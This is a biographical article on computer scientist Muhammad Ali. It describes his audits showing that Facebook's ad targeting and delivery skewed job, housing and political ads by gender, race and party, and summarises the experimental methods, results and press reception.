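# Muhammad Ali, computer scientist and auditor of online advertising

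## Education and first research on online advertising, 2011 to 2018

Muhammad Ali is a Pakistani computer scientist who studies how online platforms choose which ads each person sees. His best-known paper, *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019), showed that Facebook's own system delivered job and housing ads unevenly by gender and race, even when the advertiser had aimed them at everyone. He received his doctorate from Northeastern University in Boston in 2023 and stayed as a postdoctoral researcher.

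Ali studied computer science at the National University of Computer and Emerging Sciences (FAST-NUCES) in Lahore from 2011 to 2015. From August 2015 to March 2016 he worked as a backend engineer at Patari, a music platform in the same city, where he laid the groundwork for its social features. He moved to Germany in 2016 for a master's degree at Saarland University in Saarbrücken. From June 2017 to August 2018 he was also a research assistant in Krishna Gummadi's group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. His projects there included auditing algorithms, using web data for demography, and measuring urban segregation.

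### How an ad reaches a user

A platform like Facebook holds far more content than anyone could look at, so it personalizes what it shows, selecting the content it predicts each user will find relevant. Ads go through this selection too, but only after the advertiser has had some influence over who sees them. Ali's dissertation, *Measuring the Harms of Personalization through Advertising* (2023), describes the steps in this process.

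The advertiser supplies the ad creative (the headline, text and image), a budget and an objective, such as getting as many clicks as possible. The advertiser then chooses which users may be shown the ad, a step called ad targeting. Facebook reviews the ad, usually within half an hour in Ali's experience, and then begins ad delivery, in which the platform chooses which users in the targeted audience see the ad. The advertiser has much less control over delivery than over targeting.

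Each time Facebook has space to show a user an ad, it holds an auction among the ads whose target audience includes that user. The result depends on the bid, the estimated action rate and the quality of the ad. Facebook normally places the bid on the advertiser's behalf, out of the advertiser's budget. The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of whether the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Facebook judges quality partly from the reactions of people who have viewed or hidden the ad. It does not publish exactly how the auction works, but it tells advertisers that a relevant ad can win against higher bids.

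Suppose an employer advertising a nursing job and another advertising a trucking job bid the same amount to reach the same woman, and their ads are of equal quality. If Facebook's system predicts that she is more likely to click on the nursing ad, she will tend to see that ad, even though neither employer asked for this.

Outsiders cannot inspect the code or data behind such predictions, but they can run an algorithm audit, which tests a system by varying its inputs and measuring its outputs. Advertising suits this kind of test unusually well, because an auditor can buy ads like any other customer and Facebook reports on who saw them. Even before an ad runs, the page for buying ads estimates how many users a given choice of audience would reach. Ali's experiments in Saarbrücken relied on those estimates and did not involve showing anyone an ad.

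The earliest publication on Ali's CV is *On Quantifying Knowledge Segregation in Society*, a four-page position paper for a workshop in August 2017. Chakraborty, Ali and colleagues wanted to measure the "echo chamber" in news. They took five dimensions that sociologists use to measure residential segregation (evenness, exposure, concentration, centralization and clustering) and replaced neighborhoods with kinds of information. A person lives in one neighborhood but may follow several kinds of news, so a user with access to two kinds counted as half a person in each.

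They tried two of the five measures on the followers of 400 US news pages on Facebook, which they sorted into five groups from very conservative to very liberal. Hispanic users had the most even access across the groups, and Asian American users had the least even. Among political groups, very conservative users had the most uneven access and the least in common with very liberal ones. That last finding is less striking than it sounds, because they had sorted the pages by their followers' politics. Following a page is also only a rough measure of reading it. As a proof of concept, the test showed how much an outsider could learn about Facebook's users from the counts meant for advertisers.

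### The 2018 study of discriminatory targeting

In October 2016, ProPublica reporters Julia Angwin and Terry Parris bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories. They targeted users looking for a home and excluded those Facebook had labeled as having a Black, Asian-American or Hispanic "ethnic affinity". Facebook approved the ad in 15 minutes, according to ProPublica's *Facebook lets advertisers exclude users by race*. ProPublica later clarified that the ad did not itself offer housing, but US law forbids housing ads that indicate a racial preference, and the test showed that advertisers could make one with Facebook's tools. Facebook replied that it assigned "ethnic affinity" based on the pages and posts a user had liked, and that the label was not the same as race.

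The following month Facebook said it would disable the label for ads offering housing, employment or credit, as Fortune (2016) reported. ProPublica found in 2017 that discriminatory housing ads were still getting through. Fortune's *Facebook suspends ad targeting that allows for discrimination* (2017) reported that Facebook then stopped advertisers from excluding people by "multicultural affinity", the label's new name, until it could better prevent misuse.

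Both remedies removed a label. *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising* (Speicher, Ali and colleagues, 2018) investigated whether removing labels could work at all. Till Speicher of the Max Planck Institute was the first of the nine authors, Ali the second, and Alan Mislove, a professor at Northeastern, the last. They presented the paper in New York in February 2018, at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, and Ali lists it as a nominee for best paper.

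They had to settle first what would count as discriminatory targeting. Judging advertisers by intent is hard to do from outside and excuses the merely careless. Judging them by process, meaning whether they used a forbidden attribute, was in effect what Facebook was doing. The paper proposed to look only at who ends up in the target audience, however the advertiser arrived at it. Its basic quantity compares two rates of selection:

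representation ratio = (T₁ / R₁) ÷ (T₀ / R₀)

Here R₁ is the number of users with a sensitive trait for whom the ad would be relevant, and T₁ is the number of those users the advertiser targets. R₀ and T₀ are the same counts for users without the trait. The paper defines disparity as the ratio or its inverse, whichever is larger, so excluding a group and targeting it disproportionately both give a value above 1.

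Suppose an ad for a flat would be relevant to 500 Black users and 2,000 others. If the landlord's settings include 100 of the Black users and 600 of the others, they reach 20 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second. The representation ratio is 0.67 and the disparity is 1.5. The authors suggested 1.25 as a reasonable limit, based on the "80 percent" rule of thumb for disparate impact (1 divided by 0.8 is 1.25), so this landlord's targeting would count as discriminatory.

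The weak point is R, the relevant audience, because an outsider has no list of the people who would find an ad useful. An ad for men's clothes may properly go mostly to men, but the same audience for a well-paid job would be a problem. Speicher and colleagues assumed that the relevant audience had the same make-up as the general population, which seems reasonable for housing but less so for a job that requires a particular license.

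With the measure in hand, they went through the three ways in which Facebook let advertisers pick an audience.

A custom audience is a list of specific people that an advertiser uploads, using phone numbers or other personal details, for the platform to match to its users. Several US states publish voter rolls that include race. The researchers downloaded North Carolina's, which had some 7.5 million records, and for each trait they studied, they uploaded the details of 10,000 random voters who had it. Facebook could show ads to between 57 and 71 percent of the people on each list. It estimated that 91 percent of the matched users on the women's list were women, and that 82.5 percent of those on the Black voters' list had the African American affinity label, while Black voters made up 22 percent of the voter roll.

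For Asian voters the corresponding figure was 29 percent. The researchers suspected that Facebook often did not know these users' race. If so, the problem is, if anything, worse, because the list contained only people registered as Asian, whatever label Facebook had given them. An advertiser who uploads names and phone numbers has used no sensitive attribute, and the platform may not have the information it would need to notice that the list selects people by race.

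Facebook kept more than 1,100 ready-made attributes on its US users, plus hundreds of thousands of free-form interests. In the North Carolina data, Black users were about 7 times as likely as others to carry the African American affinity label, 6.4 times as likely to carry the label "very liberal" and 4.9 times as likely to have an interest in online games. For Asian users, political leaning, frequent travel and vegetarianism were all stronger predictors than the ethnic label. Using such attributes as stand-ins for race limits an ad's reach, since the "very liberal" label covered only about 12 percent of the population tested.

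Free-form interests could single out a group even more precisely. Among people interested in BlackNews.com, 89 percent had African American affinity, compared with 16 percent of US Facebook users. Advertisers did not need to know such interests in advance, because Facebook's tools suggested related ones. The authors started from "Fox", whose audience was 37 percent conservative, and followed the suggestions in six steps to "The Sean Hannity Show", whose audience was 95 percent conservative.

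To build a look-alike audience, an advertiser gives Facebook a list of existing customers, and Facebook finds other users who resemble them. The researchers supplied lists of 10,000 voters of a single race and got back five audiences of about 4.2 million people each, ranked by similarity. Most of the racial bias in the lists remained in the larger audiences. African American affinity was 5.5 times as common in the list of Black voters as among US users generally, and 5.2 times as common in the closest look-alike audience. The disparity shrank as the resemblance weakened, but the disparity ratio fell below 1.25 in only one of the look-alike audiences built from single-race lists.

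A ban on sensitive attributes fails because other attributes can stand in for the banned ones, and two of the three methods don't require the advertiser to select any attributes. Speicher and colleagues wanted platforms to measure the resulting audience instead. They also suggested using the look-alike tool to add similar users from under-represented groups, but they did not test this.

The study demonstrated what a malicious advertiser could do, hence the word "potential" in its title, but it contains no evidence on how many did. Its check on the audiences also relied on Facebook's estimates, which record ethnic affinity rather than race. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) later found that major political advertisers had used innocuous-looking proxies for sensitive attributes before the 2022 US midterm elections, after Facebook removed the attributes themselves. This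 is evidence of actual use, though in politics rather than housing. *How Facebook’s Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity* reported that the look-alike tool still produced racially skewed lists when the advertiser's own list was skewed, as did a second version that Facebook had built specifically to leave out sensitive demographic attributes.

### The master's thesis and the question it left open

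In the look-alike experiment, the advertiser introduced the bias and Facebook selected the people. Ali's master's thesis, which he finished under Gummadi in August 2018, focused more on the platform and did not assume a malicious advertiser. *Measuring Bias in Facebook's Ad-Targeting Attributes* (Ali, 2018) examined whether the interests that Facebook infers about its users differ by gender, ethnicity and income. If they do, an honest advertiser who targets "engineering" would reach a skewed audience without knowing it.

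He collected audience estimates for 323 interests and 264 behaviors, then compared a few job and finance categories with a survey of 300 Americans. The gender gap in engineering was smaller on Facebook than in the survey, where 22 percent of men and 8 percent of women had an interest in engineering work. Facebook's figures were 9 and 6 percent. In agriculture, Facebook showed more interested women than men, while the survey showed the reverse. Ali thought the smaller gaps might help even out who hears about jobs.

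Facebook labeled 52 percent of women as interested in design, compared with 12 percent in the survey, and Ali suspected that the label had little to do with design jobs. If so, the engineering label may not track career interest either, and a small gap in it would be weak evidence about fairness.

The finance results worried him more. On Facebook, inferred interest in gambling fell as income rose, so advertisers targeting that interest were more likely to reach poorer users. In the survey, interest in gambling rose slightly with income. Some of the survey's income brackets had as few as 25 people, too few to support a trend well, but the risk Ali described does not depend on the survey. Clicks on ads affect the inferred interests, which affect the ads users see next, so a small difference could grow.

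He could not measure whether it did grow, because audience estimates only describe who could see an ad, not who sees it after the auction. In the thesis, he listed the effect of these inferences on ad delivery as future work. Studying that effect required paying for real ads and tracking who saw them.

Ali started at Northeastern that September. Mislove, his co-author on the 2018 paper, became his adviser. The two were also connected through Gummadi, who had co-advised Mislove's doctorate at Rice University a decade earlier.

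## The 2019 audit of Facebook's job and housing ads

Ali and his colleagues credit initial experiments by Hannah Masuga with inspiring his best-known study. Masuga was a graduate fellow at Upturn, a Washington nonprofit that works on digital rights. Miranda Bogen and Aaron Rieke of Upturn became co-authors, along with Mislove and Aleksandra Korolova, a computer scientist then at the University of Southern California. Ali and Piotr Sapiezynski, a postdoctoral researcher in Mislove's group, were equal first authors. The two created the ads, according to Northeastern University, and Ali later called Sapiezynski his closest collaborator and an informal adviser.

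Ali and his colleagues wanted to know whether an ad aimed at everyone could still reach a skewed audience because of ad delivery alone. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker had found that their ads for education in science and technology reached more men than women, although women clicked on them more often. They suspected this was because women were more expensive to reach. Nobody had separated the effect of market prices from the effect of Facebook's predictions about who would find an ad relevant.

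### How the experiments worked

The researchers ran two or more ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and varied the ads themselves. Other advertisers competed equally against each ad, so competition could not explain differences in the kinds of people the ads reached. The team spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, which Facebook showed millions of times. The ads linked to real websites, so anyone who clicked on a job ad found actual job listings.

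Gender was fairly easy to measure, because Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women an ad has reached. The researchers collected these counts every two minutes. To build their audiences, they generated 20 lists of a million random phone numbers each, and Facebook matched each list to about 220,000 users. Separate custom audiences kept copies of the same ad from bidding against each other.

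Facebook does not report the race of an ad's viewers, but it does report their media market, a group of counties that receive similar television and radio stations. North Carolina's voter roll, which Ali had already used in the 2018 study, records each voter's race and address. The researchers used it to build a custom audience of 400,000 white voters from the markets around Raleigh, Durham and Wilmington, and 400,000 Black voters from a second group of markets that included Charlotte and Greensboro. They could then infer a viewer's race from the market, counting a viewer in Raleigh as white and one in Charlotte as Black.

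Suppose an ad reaches 3,000 people in the first group of markets and 1,000 in the second. Its estimated audience is 75 percent white. To allow for chance, the researchers put a 99 percent confidence interval around each such share:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share (0.75), n is the number of people reached (4,000) and z is 2.576, the value for a 99 percent interval. The interval runs from about 73 to 77 percent.

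That figure alone does not show skew, even though the advertiser uploaded equal numbers of each race, because more of the white voters might have Facebook accounts, or they might have been online more that afternoon. If a second ad, running at the same time and aimed at the same people, reaches an audience that is 45 percent white, those explanations cannot account for the difference, because they apply equally to both ads. The researchers spoke of skew only when they had a comparison like this.

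Another weakness of the method is that it cannot separate the effects of race and region. If house hunters around Raleigh wanted cheap houses and those around Charlotte wanted luxury apartments, whatever their race, an ad for cheap houses would go mostly to Raleigh. Everyone in the audience there is white, so the regional preference would look like racial skew. The researchers therefore made a second audience of the same size, with Black voters around Raleigh and white voters around Charlotte. A purely regional preference would make the same ad look skewed toward Black users in this audience, so region cannot explain a skew toward white users in both.

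About 10 percent of delivery went to people outside the chosen markets, whose race the team could not infer. This share was similar whatever the ad was for, so it probably added more noise than bias to the results. The method also left out everyone who was neither Black nor white, and the gender counts covered only users whom Facebook listed as male or female.

### What made the audience change

The first experiment tested Lambrecht and Tucker's suspicion that women cost more to reach. The team ran one ad with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50, changing nothing else. The audience was over 55 percent men at very low budgets and under 45 percent at high ones. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the ad targeted all US users and −0.73 for the phone-number audiences. These results fit the idea that advertisers with little money lose the auctions for women.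 A small employer could therefore get a mostly male audience without Facebook making any judgment about the job. In the later experiments, the researchers gave equal budgets to the ads they were comparing.

They then tested ad content with one ad about bodybuilding and another about cosmetics, targeting neither by gender. On average, the complete bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was over 75 percent men, and the cosmetics ad reached one that was over 90 percent women.

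To find out which part of the ads caused the gender difference in their audiences, the researchers stripped the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads down to a blank white image with no text or headline, leaving only the links to bodybuilding.com and elle.com. The audience was then 48 percent male for the bodybuilding ad and 40 percent male for the cosmetics ad. Restoring the text or the headline changed little, but restoring the image made the bodybuilding ad's audience 91 percent male and the cosmetics ad's 5 percent male.

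When the researchers swapped the two images, the cosmetics ad with a bodybuilding picture reached roughly equal numbers of men and women, while the bodybuilding ad with a cosmetics picture reached more women than men. The picture therefore had the largest effect on who saw the ad, but it was not the only factor.

These skews were present from the start of a run, before many people could have reacted to the ad. In another test, the team ran the original ads for six and a half hours and then swapped their images. Within an hour, the gender proportions had reversed. Men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before the swap, so a change in viewers' behavior probably wasn't the cause. Facebook appeared to be analyzing the images automatically to predict who would be interested.

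To test this, the researchers took five pictures that would stereotypically appeal to men and five that would stereotypically appeal to women, and made copies that were 98 percent transparent. The files still contained the image data, but on a white background a person would see only a white square. The researchers checked this with a trial run targeted at themselves. When the objective was clicks, Facebook's system adjusted the contrast and made the pictures visible again, so they used the objective of reaching as many people as possible.

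The researchers ran the ten visible pictures, the ten invisible ones and five truly blank images at the same time, all with the same text. In the phone-number audiences, men made up 43 percent of the people reached by ads with masculine pictures and 39 percent of those reached by ads with feminine pictures. When the ads targeted all US users, the figures were 58 and 44 percent. The invisible pictures produced nearly the same audiences as their visible versions. Viewers could not have been responding to pictures they could not see, so this is strong evidence that Facebook was classifying images automatically and using the result to steer delivery. The test does not show how the classifier worked or what categories it used.

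### The job and housing ads

For most of the study, the team avoided subjects protected by discrimination law. They advertised jobs and housing only to check whether the same effects appeared there. Before that, they ran ads for lists of the year's best albums. The audience for a general top 30 list was 45 percent white, compared with 80 percent for a country music list and 13 percent for a hip-hop list. Ali and colleagues acknowledged that this could be seen as the system showing people relevant ads, as intended.

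They then advertised eleven jobs: lumberjack, taxi driver, janitor, secretary, supermarket clerk, restaurant cashier, preschool teacher, nurse, doctor, lawyer and AI developer. They made five versions of the ad for each job, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no people. They ran all 55 ads for 24 hours, targeting the same audience in North Carolina.

Together, the five lumber ads reached an audience that was over 90 percent men and over 70 percent white, while the five janitor ads reached one that was over 65 percent women and over 75 percent Black. The most extreme results highlighted in the paper's introduction include an 85 percent female audience for supermarket cashier jobs and a 75 percent Black audience for taxi jobs. The opening and closing chapters of Ali's dissertation instead put the janitor audience at nearly 75 percent female and nearly 60 percent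 Black, although the chapter that reprints the study keeps the original figures.

With so many ads, a few large differences could appear by chance. The researchers therefore compared all 55 pairs of jobs using a significance threshold of about 0.0002 instead of 0.01, and most of the differences remained significant.

The racial figures for job ads are less reliable than the gender figures. The job ads targeted a larger audience of about 1.8 million voter records, in which the white voters again came from one group of markets and the Black voters from the other, with no swapped version for comparison. Some of the apparent racial skew might therefore be regional, a problem that gets little attention in the paper. Only a very strong regional difference could explain a gap as wide as the one between the lumberjack and janitor ads, but smaller gaps deserve more caution.

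The study could not establish which features of a job ad caused its skew, because the text, image and link all changed from job to job. A later paper from Mislove's university found that delivery depended on who was pictured in the ad, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s ad delivery algorithm is discriminating based on race, gender and age*.

For housing, the researchers used both the original and the swapped audience. They advertised cheap and luxury homes, to rent and to buy, alongside a generic ad that linked to Google. An estimated 27 percent of the luxury rental ad's audience was white, compared with 49 percent for the ad for cheap houses to buy. The audiences differed little by gender. The generic ad's audience was about as heavily Black as the luxury rental ad's, so it is surprising that the ad for cheap houses reached a much whiter audience than the generic ad.

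Press coverage gave different housing figures. In April 2019, The Intercept quoted the researchers as saying that some housing ads had gone to audiences over 85 percent white and others to audiences over 65 percent Black. The Economist's *Facebook's ad system seems to discriminate by race and gender* reported that the audience for ads for cheap houses was 85 percent white when the ads pictured a white family and about 73 percent white when they pictured a Black family. These stories covered the first version of the paper, before peer review. The shares of 27 and 49 percent come from the accepted version, which reports ads that varied by price and type of property. The conclusion of Ali's dissertation nevertheless gives figures like the earlier ones, with audiences over 85 percent white for some ads for homes to buy and 35 percent white for some rental ads. Both versions report large racial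 differences between the audiences for housing ads, but the accepted figures are better to cite.

### Could interests or qualifications explain it?

Ali and colleagues could not say how Facebook delivered job or housing ads in general. Their lumberjack ads went mainly to white men, but another employer's might not. They thought real ads probably had the same problem, since they had found it so easily in a small set of their own. That seems a fair expectation, but the study did not measure it. They also did not treat skew as wrong in itself. They wrote that a skewed audience for cosmetics ads might reinforce a stereotype but was unlikely to break a law, whereas a skewed audience for job or housing ads could.

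The 2019 study had no information on users' qualifications, so it could not rule out that Facebook was only being efficient. If few women have experience in the lumber industry, showing them fewer lumber ads wastes less of the employer's money. That explanation is not very convincing for janitor and supermarket cashier jobs.

Korolova took up this objection with Basileal Imana and John Heidemann in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021). They advertised similar jobs at pairs of companies whose workforces differed by gender. One pair of ads sought delivery drivers for Domino's, where the drivers were mostly men, and Instacart, where more of them were women. Someone who can deliver pizza can also deliver groceries, so qualifications should not affect which of the two ads a person sees. Facebook still showed the Domino's ad to a larger share of men. Using the same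 method, they found no such skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that a job platform can avoid it.

This answers the objection about qualifications well for gender. It does not settle the matter for race, which the 2021 audit did not test.

Users' interest is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because Facebook's delivery system follows predicted interest. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad-serving algorithm discriminates by gender and race* (2019) explained how the system could discriminate without anyone intending it. If minority users had clicked more on rental ads in the past, a system trained on those clicks would keep showing them rentals. The invisible pictures show that Facebook could steer an ad without using viewers' reactions to it, but its predictions of their interest could still have been right on average.

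A prediction that is accurate on average can still keep the lumber job ad from a woman who would have applied. Ali and colleagues pointed out that someone who wants to see ads meant for other people can buy a different newspaper. On Facebook, the woman could remove some of the interests the company had assigned to her, but she had no control over a prediction that she was *not* interested in something. Neither she nor the employer would know that Facebook hadn't shown her the ad.

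The study also made Facebook's existing remedies look inadequate. The company had been restricting ad targeting, which does not address skew that arises in delivery. The restrictions could even worsen that skew, because advertisers who cannot target narrowly will choose larger audiences, which gives Facebook more choice over who sees the ads.

Ali and colleagues suggested several alternatives without testing them. Facebook could show some ads to a random sample of the target audience, or move jobs and housing into a separate listing that people search for themselves. It could also let advertisers ask for a particular demographic balance, within the law, or build a fairness requirement into the delivery system. Switching off the predictions would not be enough, because the budget experiment had shown that the market can skew an audience too. Mislove told Northeastern University that he did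 not know how to fix the market's effect without giving up such ads altogether.

### Publication and reception

The investigation took six months, and Mislove worried that another group would publish first because the effect was so obvious. On March 28, 2019, the US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination, partly over ad delivery. Facebook replied that the department had no evidence that Facebook's AI systems discriminated. The researchers released their paper six days later.

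The Economist asked six experts to look at the audit, and all six said it appeared sound. Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan, who was not involved, told the magazine that Facebook was making "drastic, important, and potentially illegal editorial decisions" through its algorithms. On his homepage, Ali lists coverage in Vox, WIRED, The Verge, Breitbart and several other outlets.

Facebook did not publicly dispute the results. Its spokesperson Joe Osborne said the company opposed discrimination in any form, had changed its targeting tools as "only a first step", and was "exploring more changes" after looking at ad delivery, according to Vice's *Researchers Find Facebook’s Ad Targeting Algorithm Is Inherently Biased*. The Economist took a nearly identical statement to mean that Facebook accepted the findings, though the statement did not say so. When the 2021 audit appeared, The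 Intercept (2021) concluded that the company did not seem to have gone much beyond that first step.

The researchers made one change to the paper at Facebook's request, adding the word "estimated" to "fraction of white users" in the charts. This was fair, since they had inferred race from location. They also corrected the first version's claim that 40 to 50 percent of ads went to people outside the chosen media markets. The real figure was about 10 percent. After a reader, Martin Goodson, pointed out errors in the confidence intervals, they recalculated them by the method described above, and their conclusions stayed the same.

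In October 2019, Mislove told members of Congress about the findings before Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the House Financial Services Committee. The committee's chair, Maxine Waters, raised the problem in her opening statement, according to Northeastern University's *Advertisers might not know it, but Facebook’s ad delivery service still discriminates* (2019).

The peer-reviewed version came out that November at CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work, in Austin, Texas, with "skewed outcomes" in the title changed to "biased outcomes". Ali's accounts of the award it won there differ slightly. On his CV he lists a "Diversity & Inclusion Award, Honorable Mention", which reads like a runner-up prize, but in his dissertation he claims both an honorable mention and the Diversity and Inclusion Award. The paper is one of five on the conference's own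 list of those that received the diversity recognition, CSCW's *Diversity & Inclusion Lunch* (2019), so it was a full recipient. Honorable mentions for best paper were a separate distinction that year (CU Boulder 2019), and the diversity list does not include them, so Ali is the only source for the paper's honorable mention.

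## Political ads, scam ads and the dissertation, 2019 to 2023

In December 2019, a month after the Austin conference, Ali and Sapiezynski released a second audit, *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019), with Korolova, Mislove and Rieke. They investigated whether a political campaign on Facebook can reach voters who disagree with it, or whether ad delivery steers its ads toward people already on its side. They worried that voters would hear only one side, and that Facebook was setting the price campaigns paid to reach opposing voters. They were not looking for illegal discrimination, because US discrimination law does not cover political ads the way it covers job and housing ads.

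In October 2019, Twitter decided to ban political ads, and Google soon limited how narrowly campaigns could target them. Mislove told The Washington Post, in *Facebook’s ad tools subsidize partisanship, research shows* (2019), that ending narrow targeting would not solve the problem, because Facebook would still select the users it predicted would be interested.

### Ads for Trump and Sanders

The team registered as a political advertiser and spent about $13,700. Most of their ads were copies of real ads for Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. The researchers chose these two because, when they designed the experiments in July 2019, each had spent more on Facebook than any other major candidate in his party, so a small extra budget was least likely to affect their campaigns. For comparison, the team also ran a neutral ad that encouraged people to vote.

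Facebook does not tell advertisers which party an ad's viewers belong to, so the researchers adapted the method they had used to infer race. As Ali describes in his dissertation, they built one audience from registered Democrats in one group of North Carolina media markets and registered Republicans in another, then built a second audience with the parties swapped. They trimmed the lists until Facebook's estimates of daily reach were about the same for both parties.

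The audience for the Sanders ad was about 69 percent Democratic, compared with 47 percent for the neutral ad and 39 percent for the Trump ad. The difference from the neutral ad was much larger for the Sanders ad, at about 22 points, than for the Trump ad, at about 8.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with donors to either side. They took names from federal donation records, added smaller donors from the Democratic fundraising platform ActBlue, and split the whole country's media markets into two groups. This time they found no significant skew. They suggested that Facebook might not have enough data about these users to judge what was relevant to them, which would be surprising for political donors, but they did not test this directly.

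The skew appeared again when the researchers used Facebook's own labels for people likely to engage with liberal or conservative political content. In one comparison, liberals made up over 60 percent of the audience for Democratic ads and 25 percent of the audience for Republican ads. Northeastern University's *Facebook has already decided how you’re going to vote* misreported these as the shares of liberal users who saw each ad. The researchers found a significant skew in all eight combinations of ad, audience and place they tested, though it tended to be weaker in larger audiences.

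### Ads that looked the same to users

A conservative might scroll past a Sanders ad, and Facebook might just be responding to that. To rule this out, the researchers made three ads with the same American flag and call to register to vote. Each linked to a different page on a website they controlled.

Facebook automatically visits the page an ad links to. When a request came from one of Facebook's internet addresses, the researchers' server returned a copy of Trump's campaign page, Sanders's campaign page or a neutral page about voting. Anyone else who clicked went to a government page about registering to vote. The three ads therefore looked identical to users and differed only in the page Facebook received.

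Delivery still followed party lines. Reaching the same number of people in a conservative audience cost 1.5 times as much with the hidden Sanders page as with the hidden Trump page. In a liberal audience, the Trump page cost 1.2 times as much as the Sanders page. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues reported a maximum cost ratio of 1.4 in the final version of the paper, published in March 2021 at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining.

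Like the invisible pictures in the 2019 audit, this is strong evidence that Facebook was acting on its own reading of the content. Facebook may still have learned how to treat such pages from people's reactions to earlier ads, but the experiment could not show whether it had. As a result, two local candidates could run the same ad on an issue they agree on and pay different prices because of what else is on their websites.

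### The price of reaching the other side

In the largest experiment, the researchers ran real campaign ads for a week, spending up to $100 a day on each combination of ad and audience. They told Facebook to show an ad to each person at most once that week, which forced the system to work through the whole audience instead of returning to the most receptive people.

On the first day, the Trump ad reached 7,588 conservatives and the Sanders ad 4,772. A thousand showings cost $10.98 for the Trump ad and $15.39 for the Sanders ad. The neutral ad cost about the same to show to liberals as to conservatives, so conservatives were not simply more expensive to reach.

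Costs rose as the ads used up the cheaper users. The first thousand liberals cost the Sanders ad about $5 and the first thousand conservatives about $10. Once it had reached 10,000 people in each audience, another thousand liberals cost about $15 and another thousand conservatives about $37. By the end of the week, the Sanders ad had reached 17,964 conservatives and the Trump ad 21,792, a gap of 18 percent. (The dissertation puts the shortfall at "over 25%", which does not fit these counts.)

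In his closing chapter, Ali summarizes the premium for reaching the other side as 50 to 300 percent, "even when the ads look identical to the users themselves". This combines results from two experiments. The premium was 20 to 50 percent for the ads that looked identical, and 100 to 300 percent for the real ads over the week. The larger figures may include the effect of users' reactions, since real ads that drew a higher share of positive reactions also tended to cost less.

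The team repeated parts of the study with a second advertising account, with different budgets and with the ads running separately, and got similar results. They could not say whether established campaigns faced the same premium. They also warned that Facebook might be amplifying "filter bubbles", in which people mostly encounter views they already hold. The results give a reason to suspect this, but the team did not measure all the political ads a person saw, or whether anyone's opinions changed.

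Facebook did not dispute the measurements. According to Northeastern University, Facebook spokesperson Joe Osborne said that it "should not come as a surprise" when ads for a candidate reach that candidate's party, and that campaigns can reach the audiences they want with the right targeting, objective and spending. Mislove called this an oversimplification, saying that Facebook also optimizes for its own profit.

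The Sanders ad reached nearly 18,000 conservatives, so Osborne was right that a campaign could reach the other side. But the campaign had to pay more than its rival to reach the same people, and Facebook did not tell it that. Laura Edelson, a New York University researcher who was not involved in the research, also questioned what Facebook meant by relevance. According to NYU Tandon's *Facebook’s ad tools subsidize partisanship, research shows*, she said that someone deciding how to vote will probably like one side's ads more, but that both sides' ads are equally relevant.

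Ali and his co-authors suggested that platforms switch off delivery optimization for political ads, or at least let advertisers do so. US broadcasters must offer rival candidates airtime on equivalent terms, but the researchers expected constitutional protections for speech to block a similar rule for online platforms. They thought laws requiring platforms to disclose more about political ads would be easier to defend legally.

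### What 132 people saw on Facebook

Until then, Ali's experiments had used ads that he and his colleagues placed themselves. For the last study in his dissertation, he collected the ads that real advertisers were showing to real users. Angelica Goetzen and Elissa Redmiles of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems joined him, Mislove and Sapiezynski. The five presented a short paper, *All Things Unequal*, at a consumer protection workshop in May 2022, while they were still collecting data. The full study, *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023), appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2023.

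They recruited 184 US Facebook users through ads on Facebook and through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each took part for three months, between November 2021 and September 2022, and could earn up to $60. The analysis covers the 132 who contributed at least 30 ads. Of these, 54 percent were women, 62 percent were white, 24 percent Black, 12 percent Hispanic and 12 percent Asian, with some people in more than one group. A third were born before 1980, and 61 percent had a bachelor's degree, compared with 33 percent of Americans.

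The participants installed a browser extension, adapted from New York University's Ad Observer, which recorded the ads in their news feeds when they used Facebook on a computer. It collected 88,509 different ads. The researchers and two hired students sorted a random sample of 32,587 by hand. They visited the advertiser's website and read customer reviews to decide whether an ad was deceptive.

Each month, participants also answered questions through the extension about what they liked or disliked in up to 35 of the ads they had seen. The table gives the share of ads in each category that participants disliked. It also gives the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone sees the same number of ads and approaches 1 if one person sees them all.

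| Category | Examples | Disliked | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially prohibited | Tobacco, weapons, multi-level marketing | 50% | 0.67 |
| Deceptive | Scams, "guaranteed" monthly income | 49% | 0.69 |
| Clickbait | Celebrity gossip, incomplete offers | 49% | 0.66 |
| Sensitive: financial | Loans, credit cards | 44% (all sensitive ads) | 0.65 |
| Sensitive: other | Weight loss, gambling, alcohol | 44% (all sensitive ads) | 0.62 |
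| Opportunity | Jobs, housing, degree programs | 32% | 0.59 |
| Healthcare | Gym equipment, health insurance | 31% | 0.60 |
| Neutral | Everyday products, local events | 29% | 0.48 |

The researchers classed ads as problematic if they were potentially prohibited, deceptive, clickbait or sensitive. Participants were more likely to say that an ad seemed like a scam if it was problematic than if it was neutral, but they disliked no more than half of the problematic ads they rated.

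Problematic ads made up 12 percent of the ads the average participant saw. The median was 10 percent, and some participants' share was more than three times that. Thirty-six participants received 80 percent of the showings of deceptive ads, while the same share of neutral ad showings was spread across 60. Some of this difference may be due to chance. The sample contained only 542 deceptive ads, about four per participant, and so few ads would be spread unevenly even if Facebook distributed them at random.

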